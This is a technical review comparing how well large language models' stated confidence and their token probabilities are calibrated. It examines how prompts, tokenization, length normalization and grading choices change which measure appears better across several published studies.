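The idea that a tuned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities comes mainly from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five models trained with RLHF: ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They reported that, for most of these models, asking for a probability gave better calibration than the model's own probabilities and often halved ECE. Later comparisons have favoured token probabilities, hedges or repeated sampling. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used the same terms for different measurements.

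### Verbalized confidence against ten samples

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which cover common misconceptions. The answers were free-form, so GPT models graded them by whether each one meant the same as the reference answer. GPT-4 graded TriviaQA because GPT-3.5's grades on that set differed too often from a human grader's. GPT-3.5 graded the other two sets, including answers it had generated itself.

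In the simplest verbalized method, the model gave one guess and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 in the same reply. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.068 with this method and 0.140 with what the paper calls "label probability".

The researchers estimated label probability by sampling rather than reading it from the logits, because many of the models they tested did not provide token probabilities. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped the equivalent ones with a GPT model, and took the largest group's share as the confidence, which is a measure of sampling consistency. The best-known evidence for preferring verbalized confidence to token probabilities therefore contains no token probabilities. Kim and Kang point out that anyone repeating the study on an open-weight model has no original token score to copy.

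Sampling many answers at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning estimates the total probability of each meaning, so in theory the resulting confidence should be close to the token probabilities. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, however. If a model gives some answer half the time, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.16. This noise is probably not the main problem, because doubling the number of samples did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration. Unanimity may matter more, because when all ten samples agree, the confidence is exactly 1. Temperature scaling leaves 1 unchanged, whereas it could lower a token probability of 0.97.

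The paper also leaves unclear whether its ECE figures average absolute or squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, because it defines ECE as an "average (squared) error". They look like absolute gaps. For a sampled version of P(True) on SciQ, ChatGPT's ECE and Brier score after temperature scaling are both 0.309. Absolute gaps would produce exactly this match if nearly all the confidences were 0 or 1, because both measures would then equal the share of answers on which the confidence was wrong. Squared gaps would have given a much smaller ECE. Still, it is safer to compare these figures with each other than with figures from other papers.

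### Where the advantage disappears

On TriviaQA, verbalized confidence had lower ECE than token probabilities for all five models, but the results differed on the other metrics. The table below shows Brier scores after temperature scaling. Selective accuracy is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is higher when a model's most confident answers are right.

| Model | ECE: ten samples | ECE: stated | Brier: ten samples | Brier: stated | Selective accuracy: ten samples | Selective accuracy: stated |
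|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.156 | 0.186 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stating confidence improved the Brier score only for ChatGPT, and by just 0.004. Claude 1 and Llama-2 had clearly worse Brier scores and selective accuracy when they stated their confidence, although their ECE improved. We would expect this pattern if stated confidence is close to accuracy on average but separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

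Part of the difference may come from the answers themselves. The sampling method returns the most common of ten answers, while the verbalized method returns a single guess. Majority voting often picks better answers, which would improve the Brier score and selective accuracy even if the confidences were no more informative. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

The evidence for verbalized confidence is strongest on TruthfulQA, where all ten samples can agree on a misconception. Across the five models, confidence estimated from the samples had Brier scores between 0.335 and 0.405 even after temperature scaling, while a constant 50% confidence would have scored 0.25. Verbalized confidence did better than sampling for every model, scoring between 0.204 and 0.322, but for ChatGPT and Llama-2 it was still worse than a constant 50%.

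Verbalized confidence from a single guess had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, a lower Brier score in 10, and higher selective accuracy in 8. The halving of ECE also depends partly on the prompt. With one guess, ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ fell only from 0.256 to 0.234, and the large reductions on that question set came from prompts that asked for several guesses. Tian and colleagues describe the Llama-2 results as mixed and limit their conclusions to short factual answers.

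### A tuned threshold against the word "certain"

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) used real token probabilities in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two versions of GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Each model answered in a few words and then added "certain" or "uncertain". The token score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as length-normalized likelihood.

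Verbalized confidence was either "certain" or "uncertain", so the researchers used a threshold to convert the continuous token score into the same two labels. They chose the best threshold using 20% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Their main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that are either right and "certain" or wrong and "uncertain". Alignment was higher for token probability than for verbalized confidence in all four models.

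These models answered most of the questions incorrectly, so a system that always outputs "uncertain" is a useful baseline. Its alignment equals the model's error rate, and the last column below shows how much higher the alignment of token probability was.

| Model | Model's own word | Token probability | Always "uncertain" | Gain over always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% | 2.1 points |
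| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% | 5.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% | 9.7 points |

Most of the advantage therefore comes from the threshold, which was adjusted to how often the model was wrong, while the verbalized answers were not. The published figures imply that answers marked "certain" were right only 34% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Anyone who used the same labelled questions to adjust the verbalized answers would have treated "certain" as "uncertain" too, and verbalized confidence would have matched the fourth column. Token probability would still have led, but by 2 to 10 points instead of 9 to 27.

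Ni and colleagues also compare the two measures by the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which needs no threshold. Token probability had the higher Spearman correlation in six of eight combinations of model and question set. The exceptions were Mistral on Natural Questions (0.23 against 0.28 for the stated word) and GPT-3.5 Instruct on a set of obscure questions (0.41 against 0.44). The closeness of the results is a little surprising, since a two-word scale leaves all the "certain" answers tied. A stated percentage might have done better, but this experiment did not test that.

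The obscure questions came from a second experiment. The familiar set asked for a celebrity's mother or father, and the obscure set asked for a child of that parent, which is usually much harder because the parent is less famous. ChatGPT's token-probability alignment rose from 76.7% on the familiar questions to 88.2% on the obscure ones. But ChatGPT got only 13.2% of the obscure questions right, so always saying "uncertain" would have scored 86.8%, just 1.4 points below the token score. On the familiar questions, always saying "certain" would have scored 57.8%, which is 18.9 points below the token score. These comparisons suggest that, contrary to Ni and colleagues' conclusion, models do not perceive the limits of their knowledge better on unfamiliar material.

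### Eighty models on one exam

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* is the broadest comparison of single-answer methods. It covers 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. A separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read the response with the confidence number removed and scored how certain the wording sounded.

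On average, hedging language performed better than both stated numerical confidence and token probabilities, by roughly 10% on ECE and on AUROC, but the results varied considerably between models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: tokens | ECE: hedges | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
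| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.694 | 0.298 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.754 |

Of the three confidence measures, token probability had the lowest ECE but also the lowest AUROC for all five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, including the small versions. For GPT-4.1, token probabilities are therefore better for estimating how often answers are right, while either of the other measures is better for deciding which answers to check.

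Weak models account for much of the hedges' average advantage. Qwen3-0.6B answers a quarter of the questions correctly, and its stated numbers barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, yet its hedges appear to do so better than GPT-4.1's. According to the paper, small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to score such responses as uncertain. Most of these responses were also wrong, so the judge's scores separated right answers from wrong ones by detecting poor responses. This is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the model could express doubt.

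The judge's ratings may also reflect other cues. The judge was told to rate only the certainty conveyed by the answer, but it was also given the question and the explanation. Llama 4 Maverick can answer 79% of these questions itself, so it could have given lower ratings to explanations it identified as wrong. The judge's only validation was a small test of how it interprets hedging phrases in isolated sentences, which can't rule this out.

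The token score has a different problem because it is the length-normalized likelihood of the whole response, most of which is explanation. A model can be quite unsure between options B and C and still write an explanation whose individual words are all predictable. The probability of the option letter alone would be closer to the token probability used in other studies, and it might rank the answers differently.

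Missing data also affects the averages. Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's reasoning models have no token-probability results, so the token-probability average covers fewer models. The researchers dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence level, and for Qwen3-0.6B they dropped up to 5,000 of the 12,032 questions.

The claim that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 for all three channels also comes from the text of this study, but the full results support it only in part. Stated numbers improved on both ECE and AUROC at all six model sizes that have a base version, but the ECE of token probabilities got worse at all six. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.324 to 0.418, while accuracy hardly changed (52.6% before, 52.9% after). Token probabilities became better at ranking answers at five of the six sizes, and the hedges improved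 mainly in the larger models. Tuning seems to have made the token probabilities more informative but also more inflated. Because their ECE got worse, Qwen3 is not a counterexample to the view that tuning damages the calibration of token probabilities.

### Option letters and long answers in open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Tuning raised the ECE of the option-letter probabilities in all six. For Qwen3-4B, ECE rose from 0.043 in the base model to 0.242 in the tuned model with its usual chat format.

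The models' stated confidence percentages were far worse calibrated than the token probabilities of their option letters. In the tuned models, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages and from 0.11 to 0.42 for option-letter probabilities. Token probabilities had lower ECE and Brier scores than stated percentages for every model.

The gap is partly due to the study's design. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options of each question, not just the one the model would choose. The four letter probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 0.25, which is also the share of options that are right, and they cannot be overconfident on average. For the percentages, the model saw and rated one option at a time, so its four ratings did not have to add up to 100%. A model that gives every option 90% has an ECE of 0.65, even if it would give a sensible figure for its own preferred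 answer. The result is good evidence that tuned models endorse wrong answers they are shown, but weaker evidence about the usual case, in which a model rates an answer it chose.

Verbalized confidence and token probabilities both perform badly on long answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. They applied every confidence method to the same responses, so differences in the answers can't explain differences between methods. When they asked instruction-tuned models afterwards for the probability that a response was correct, the models mostly repeated a few high values, which showed no correlation with accuracy. Some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, did slightly better on the hardest questions.

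The token method in that experiment was claim-conditioned probability. It checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as doubt, and then multiplies the resulting confidences over the whole response. Average response lengths ran from 286 tokens on the easiest set to 2,403 on the hardest, and the product of that many confidences can be low even when each one is high. For example, a thousand tokens with a confidence of 0.999 each give 0.37. Only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated, but this does not show that a length-normalized likelihood, or the probability of the final answer alone, would also have failed.

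Medical questions produced a similar ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. They compared each response's average token probability, a certainty score the model gave after rereading its answer, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over the options. Most single-response methods did poorly on both ECE and AUROC. Semantic entropy did best overall and worked well even for a 3-billion-parameter model, but generating the answers took about ten times as much computation. The certainty scores became more reliable in larger models, so results from small open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

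### Recent commercial models

Direct comparisons on the newest commercial models are rare because few of those models return token probabilities. Hsiao (2026) found in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when they return any, return them for at most five candidate tokens at each step, compared with 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Hsiao used four GPT models as judges of other models' summaries and compared their scores with expert ratings. In G-Eval, the token-based method, the judge rates a summary from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities. A judge that puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gives a score of 4.4. In the verbalized method, the judge decides whether a summary meets a criterion and states its confidence from 0 to 100. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the verbalized scores agreed more and more closely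 with the experts, while the agreement of the G-Eval scores rose and fell. In the two GPT-5 models, the verbalized scores' agreement also dropped less on criteria where the experts disagreed among themselves.

This is the clearest sign that the balance may have shifted toward verbalized confidence in newer models, but it concerns rank agreement with human ratings of quality, not calibration on questions with right answers. The prompts also differ, since Hsiao's full verbalized prompt warns the judge that it has been overconfident and tells it to argue both sides before deciding, and the G-Eval prompt does neither. A plainer verbalized prompt also improved across the generations, so the extra instructions can't explain the whole trend. The limit of five candidate tokens might slightly disadvantage G-Eval in the newer models, because any probability on a rating outside the top five is lost.

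Results that favour token probabilities can also depend on unequal treatment. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), ECE was 0.16 to 0.27 for verbalized confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, but the researchers had recalibrated only the token probabilities before comparing them. Recalibration alone can reduce a channel's ECE to zero, as the invented channel B showed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also recalibrates token probabilities, and notes that after a long chain of thought, reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Flash can assign probabilities close to 1 to almost any final answer.

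Some evaluations measure verbalized confidence alone. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models for probabilities and scored those probabilities with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. These results are a reason not to trust a stated percentage just because a strong model produced it. But without token probabilities from the same models, they can't show whether verbalized confidence or token probabilities are better.

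### The studies side by side

The most obvious test is to compare stated probabilities with the length-normalized likelihood of the same short, free-form answers. Of the studies in the table, only Kim and Kang's does this. In 8 of its 20 combinations of model and question set, which of the two measures had the lower ECE depended on the scoring context.

| Study | Models and tasks | How verbalized confidence was read | How the probability side was read | Metric | Better channel |
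|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Five RLHF models; TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA | Probability stated with one guess | Largest share of ten samples | ECE, Brier score, selective accuracy | Verbalized on ECE (12 of 15 combinations); less clear on Brier score (10) and selective accuracy (8) |
| Ni and colleagues | Four chat models; Natural Questions, celebrity families | "Certain" or "uncertain" | Average log-probability of the answer, with a tuned threshold | Alignment with correctness | Token probability |
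| *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* | 80 models; MMLU-Pro | Number from 0 to 100; hedges scored by a judge model | Length-normalized likelihood of the whole response | ECE, AUROC | Hedges on average; token probability on ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Six tuned open models; MMLU | Percentage for each option separately | Probability of each option letter | ECE, Brier score | Token probability |
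| Müller and colleagues | Up to 20 open models; seven science and mathematics sets | Probability stated after a long answer | Product of token confidences | Calibration curves, ECE | Neither; sampling consistency did best |
| Testoni and Calixto | Ten open models; clinical questions | Certainty score after rereading the answer | Average token probability of the response | ECE, AUROC | Neither; semantic entropy over ten samples did best |
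| Hsiao | Four GPT models; judging summaries | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Average rating weighted by token probabilities | Rank correlation with experts | Verbalized for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 |
| Kim and Kang | Five tuned open models; four question sets | Probability stated with one guess | Length-normalized likelihood of the answer in three contexts | ECE, AUROC | Depends on the scoring context |

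## Experiments that change how token probabilities are read

"Token probability" covers several measurements. A researcher has to decide which tokens to read, how to combine their probabilities, whether the model answers with a letter or in free text, and what text comes before the answer. Each choice can change the confidence assigned to the same answer.

### Whole-sequence product or length-normalized likelihood

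The table below shows two invented cases. In the first, every token of an answer has a probability of 0.90. In the second, the first token has a probability of 0.40, and each later token has a probability of 0.99 because the tokens before it nearly determine it.

| Tokens in the answer | All at 0.90: product | All at 0.90: geometric mean | One doubtful token: product | One doubtful token: geometric mean |
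|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The product of the token probabilities gives the first answer a low score because the answer is long. The geometric mean corrects for length, but in the second case the averaging hides the model's only real uncertainty. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalization a heuristic and traces its popularity to a 2020 paper by Malinin and Gales.

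Both biases appear in real outputs. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) plotted confidence against output length for translation, summarization and mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidence fell as outputs got longer when measured by whole-sequence probability, but rose when measured by perplexity, the reciprocal of the length-normalized likelihood. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so both trends were misleading for translation.

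In mathematics, however, longer solutions are more often wrong, so a bias against length can help identify wrong solutions. *TokUR* (2025) reports that length normalization lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on three sets of mathematics problems. Ranking the solutions by length alone, shortest first, was competitive.

The choice between raw and normalized probabilities matters less for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares the two in the same uncertainty score, on five sets of questions about images. AUROC differed by at most 0.010. Raw probabilities gave lower ECE on two sets, and normalized probabilities gave lower ECE on the other three.

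The grading method can also favour one of the two measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of marking answers. Some word-overlap scores favour short answers, as does whole-sequence probability, and this shared bias inflates the AUROC of whole-sequence probability. Answer length alone did well as a confidence measure under these scores but came last when a language model marked the answers. Shared bias is worse than random grading error, which adds noise without favouring any method.

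### Wordings that compete for probability

Suppose a question about the first US president offers two options, "George Washington" and "John Adams", but the model sees only the question. It gives these probabilities to whole replies (again invented):

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.35 |
| "John Adams" | 0.30 |
| "George Washington" | 0.25 |
| "President Washington" | 0.10 |

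The model assigns Washington a total probability of 0.70 across different wordings, but a program that compares only the two option strings will choose Adams. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and gave "computer" and "PC" as an example of competing wordings.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the lost probability. If $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings equivalent to option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, then

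$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr).$$

In the example this is $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$. The paper also shows that the problem can't change the chosen option when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here the outside probability is 0.45 and the gap is only 0.05, so the problem could change the choice. Even when it can't, the confidence in the chosen option can still be too low.

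Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by its probability before the model saw the question. If "George Washington" had a prior probability of 0.01 and "John Adams" 0.02, the ratios would be 25 and 15, and Washington would rank first. These ratios can rank options, but they are not probabilities, so their calibration cannot be checked directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a similar correction when they read a model's confidence from the most probable of several labels. They subtracted each label's log-probability in a context without the question, because shorter labels otherwise have an advantage.

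Probability also splits among different right answers, as in the prime-number example, and grouping replies by meaning doesn't help there. According to *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), earlier datasets were inadequate for studying this because none combined questions that have several right answers with complete answer lists and control over the number of right answers.

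### Lettered options and the temperature repair

Lettered options avoid this competition. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models were well calibrated with them on BIG-Bench (a large collection of varied tasks), on MMLU, and even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for language models. Calibration almost always improved with size across base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

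These results show that a model can compare the listed options, but not that it can tell whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

The temperature of 2.5 that largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models is a strong adjustment. On a question with four options, it lowers a letter's probability from 0.99 to about 0.76, or from 0.70 to about 0.42, if the other three letters share the remaining probability equally.

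The same temperature worked on three different evaluations, which suggests that tuning had sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

### One space before the letter

Many prompts end with "Answer:", and the next token may be "D" or "D" with a leading space, which are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. The letter's probability can therefore be read from either token. *Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization for Multiple-Choice Question Answering with LLMs* (2025), which shares only its main title with Testoni and Calixto's study, compares the two on MMLU for 15 models.

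Reading the letter together with its space lowered ECE in 12 of the 15. ECE fell from 7.40% to 1.74% for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and from 2.58% to 0.50% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The choice also changed which model had the highest accuracy. But the tuned Gemma 3 4B stayed at about 20.3% either way, and the tuned Mistral 7B only improved from 12.83% to 11.98%. How the space is handled can therefore distort comparisons between base models, but it doesn't explain why these tuned models are overconfident.

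### When the first token is not the answer

Reading only the first token assumes that the reply begins with the option letter. A chat model may instead begin with "Sure", repeat the word "Answer:", or refuse. It may also begin with a valid letter that means something else, as in "A possible answer could be C".

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written answer, for six tuned models. They told the models to give only a single letter. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama model's accuracy was 41.0% when its written answers were scored and 34.9% when its first-token choices were scored.

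The disagreement was larger on opinion surveys, where refusals are common, and reached 66.2% for the same Llama model. Showing the models a sample answer often increased the disagreement. When the sample read "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat's first-token probabilities favored C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found a 56.8% mismatch between Gemma-7B's first-token and written answers. The model's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by first token and 50.8% when scored by text. Llama 2 models opened with a space token and Gemma usually with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading the second or third token instead. This made the token-based answers slightly more robust, but the written answers still changed less when the options were reordered.

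Neither study measured calibration, but a score for answer C when the model writes A violates Kim and Kang's alignment rule. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, at 13.2% for Llama-2-70B-Chat on MMLU, so these figures for small models from 2023 and 2024 should not be assumed to hold for current models.

A researcher can also start the model's reply with fixed words, so that an option letter is the natural next token. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Adding these words raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token was an option letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

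The opening words lowered adaptive calibration error in all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, and improved the Brier score in 14. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, adaptive calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.129. Accuracy also rose, from 63.1% to 68.4%, so some of the improvement comes from different answers rather than better confidence in the same answers.

### Renormalizing over the options

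Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.1% without the opening words, although its top token was rarely a letter, because the usual method compares only the letters' probabilities. It then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the four letters have probabilities of 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, which leaves a 99% chance that the model writes something else. After rescaling, the first letter gets 0.60, the same as if the original probabilities had been 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10.

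The letters are still informative after rescaling, as Llama's accuracy shows. But the rescaled value is only the probability of each letter given that the reply starts with one of them. A study that rescales should therefore also report the original total probability on the options.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured the total probability that models assigned to the possible answers. Their prompts described, for example, someone drawing a marble from a bag with known numbers of two colours. They added up the probabilities of four variants of each colour word, with and without a capital letter and a leading space. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B assigned the two colours a total probability of 0.38, and the chat version assigned them 0.80.

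They chose not to rescale the probabilities when the total is low, because a low total makes it unclear whether the model interpreted the task as intended. A high total does not guarantee good probabilities. For example, with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o put 99.7% on red.

### One answer in several contexts

These choices all concern the answer itself, but Kim and Kang changed the text before it. They tested five tuned open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B, and Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA, and four MMLU subjects, with the multiple-choice options removed. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

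Each model answered under Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is right. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized likelihood after different texts. Any difference in likelihood must therefore come from the text before the answer.

| User's message | Start of the model's reply | Mean token score | Token AUROC |
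|---|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" (the bare context) | The answer itself | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. On average, it ranked answers much better than token probability read in the bare context, but worse than token probability read in the prompt that generated the answers. Token AUROC was higher in the generating prompt than in the bare context in all 20 combinations. AUROC depends only on order, so the context must change the ranking of answers as well as the general level of the scores.

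Average ECE for the token score was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and the generating prompt (0.308), compared with 0.433 for verbalized confidence. But the token score was mostly too low in the bare context and, on average, always too high in the generating prompt. Given the mean scores in the table, a model that is right 60% of the time would be underconfident by 45 points in the bare context and overconfident by 13 in the generating prompt. A model that is right 30% of the time would be underconfident by 15 points and overconfident by 43, so the bare context would look better.

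The ECE gap between the two channels changed by 0.287 on average, close to its average size in the bare context (0.304). The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, compared with an average size of 0.145. The better channel switched in 8 of the 20 combinations under each metric, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. Without that condition, the AUROC count rises to 13.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. It was weaker in base models, where token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. But this comparison is less reliable because some base models often did not follow the requested format. The researchers could keep only 12% of one model's answers.

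### Which part of the prompt matters

The generating prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply made little difference. The instruction to give only a short guess had the largest effect, raising token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when the reply began with "Answer:" and from 0.611 to 0.719 when it began with "Guess:".

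In the "Guess:" version, adding the request for a probability raised the mean token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but changed AUROC by only 0.002. So the request affects how high the scores are more than how well they rank the answers.

Competition between wordings probably explains much of this. A chat model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" gets a low probability because of style. Asking for a brief answer removes many of the alternative wordings, so the remaining uncertainty is more about the facts. Kim and Kang do not attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt, and the size of each part's effect depends on the order in which the parts are added.

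Moving to the generating prompt from the short-guess instruction, rather than from the bare question, changes the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no change of winner then passes the test with intervals. This fits the results of *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models with ten rewordings of the same instruction, all asking for a concise answer. On two of its question sets, the confidence from token probabilities typically varied by only 0.05 to 0.06 (one standard deviation). Small rewordings of the instruction seem fairly safe, but leaving it out is not.

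Scoring an answer in the prompt that generated it also favors that answer, because greedy decoding chose it there. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, produced under the short-guess instruction. The two sets had almost the same mean score in the bare context, but in the prompt that had produced the first set, the first set's mean was 0.187 higher than the second set's. The second set also had its best AUROC, 0.775, in its own prompt, compared with 0.573 in the bare context.

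Recalibration does not remove the dependence on context. In all 20 combinations, a correction fitted in one context and applied in the other gave a worse Brier score than a correction fitted in the context where it was applied. With isotonic regression, the score was worse by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. A threshold chosen under a test prompt may therefore fail under the prompt a product uses.

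### Grading rules, formats and reference answers

Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 on the 15 combinations without TruthfulQA. The stricter rule changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the generating prompt.

A stricter grading rule lowers accuracy, so its effect on calibration depends on whether confidence is above or below accuracy to begin with. In the bare context, token scores are mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence is above it, so a stricter rule moves accuracy closer to the token scores and further from verbalized confidence. In the generating prompt, both measures are above accuracy, so a stricter rule worsens the calibration of both about equally.

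The remaining choices had smaller effects on ECE. Using the first token's probability instead of the length-normalized likelihood moved the gap by 0.054 to 0.060, and changing the ECE estimator moved it by at most 0.027 on average. These answers were short, so the choice of tokens could matter more for long ones.

With lettered options, the channel with the higher AUROC never changed. The ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on its two question sets. The plain prompt in this test already asked for only a letter, so some of the stability may come from that instruction rather than from the lettered options.

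Kim and Kang also scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, which breaks their alignment rule. In the generating prompt, the mean score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The model tends to assign the reference string a high probability when its own answer agrees with it, so this score uses information from the answer key, which a deployed system would not have.

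### Supplied answers and verbalized confidence

In another test, the researchers wrote an answer into the model's reply after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability. This shows how much verbalized confidence depends on which answer is given.

On TriviaQA, confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's main form of an answer than for the first listed alternative, even though both were correct. When the model answered correctly, its own wording matched the main form 77% of the time and the alternative 18% of the time, so familiarity may explain the difference.

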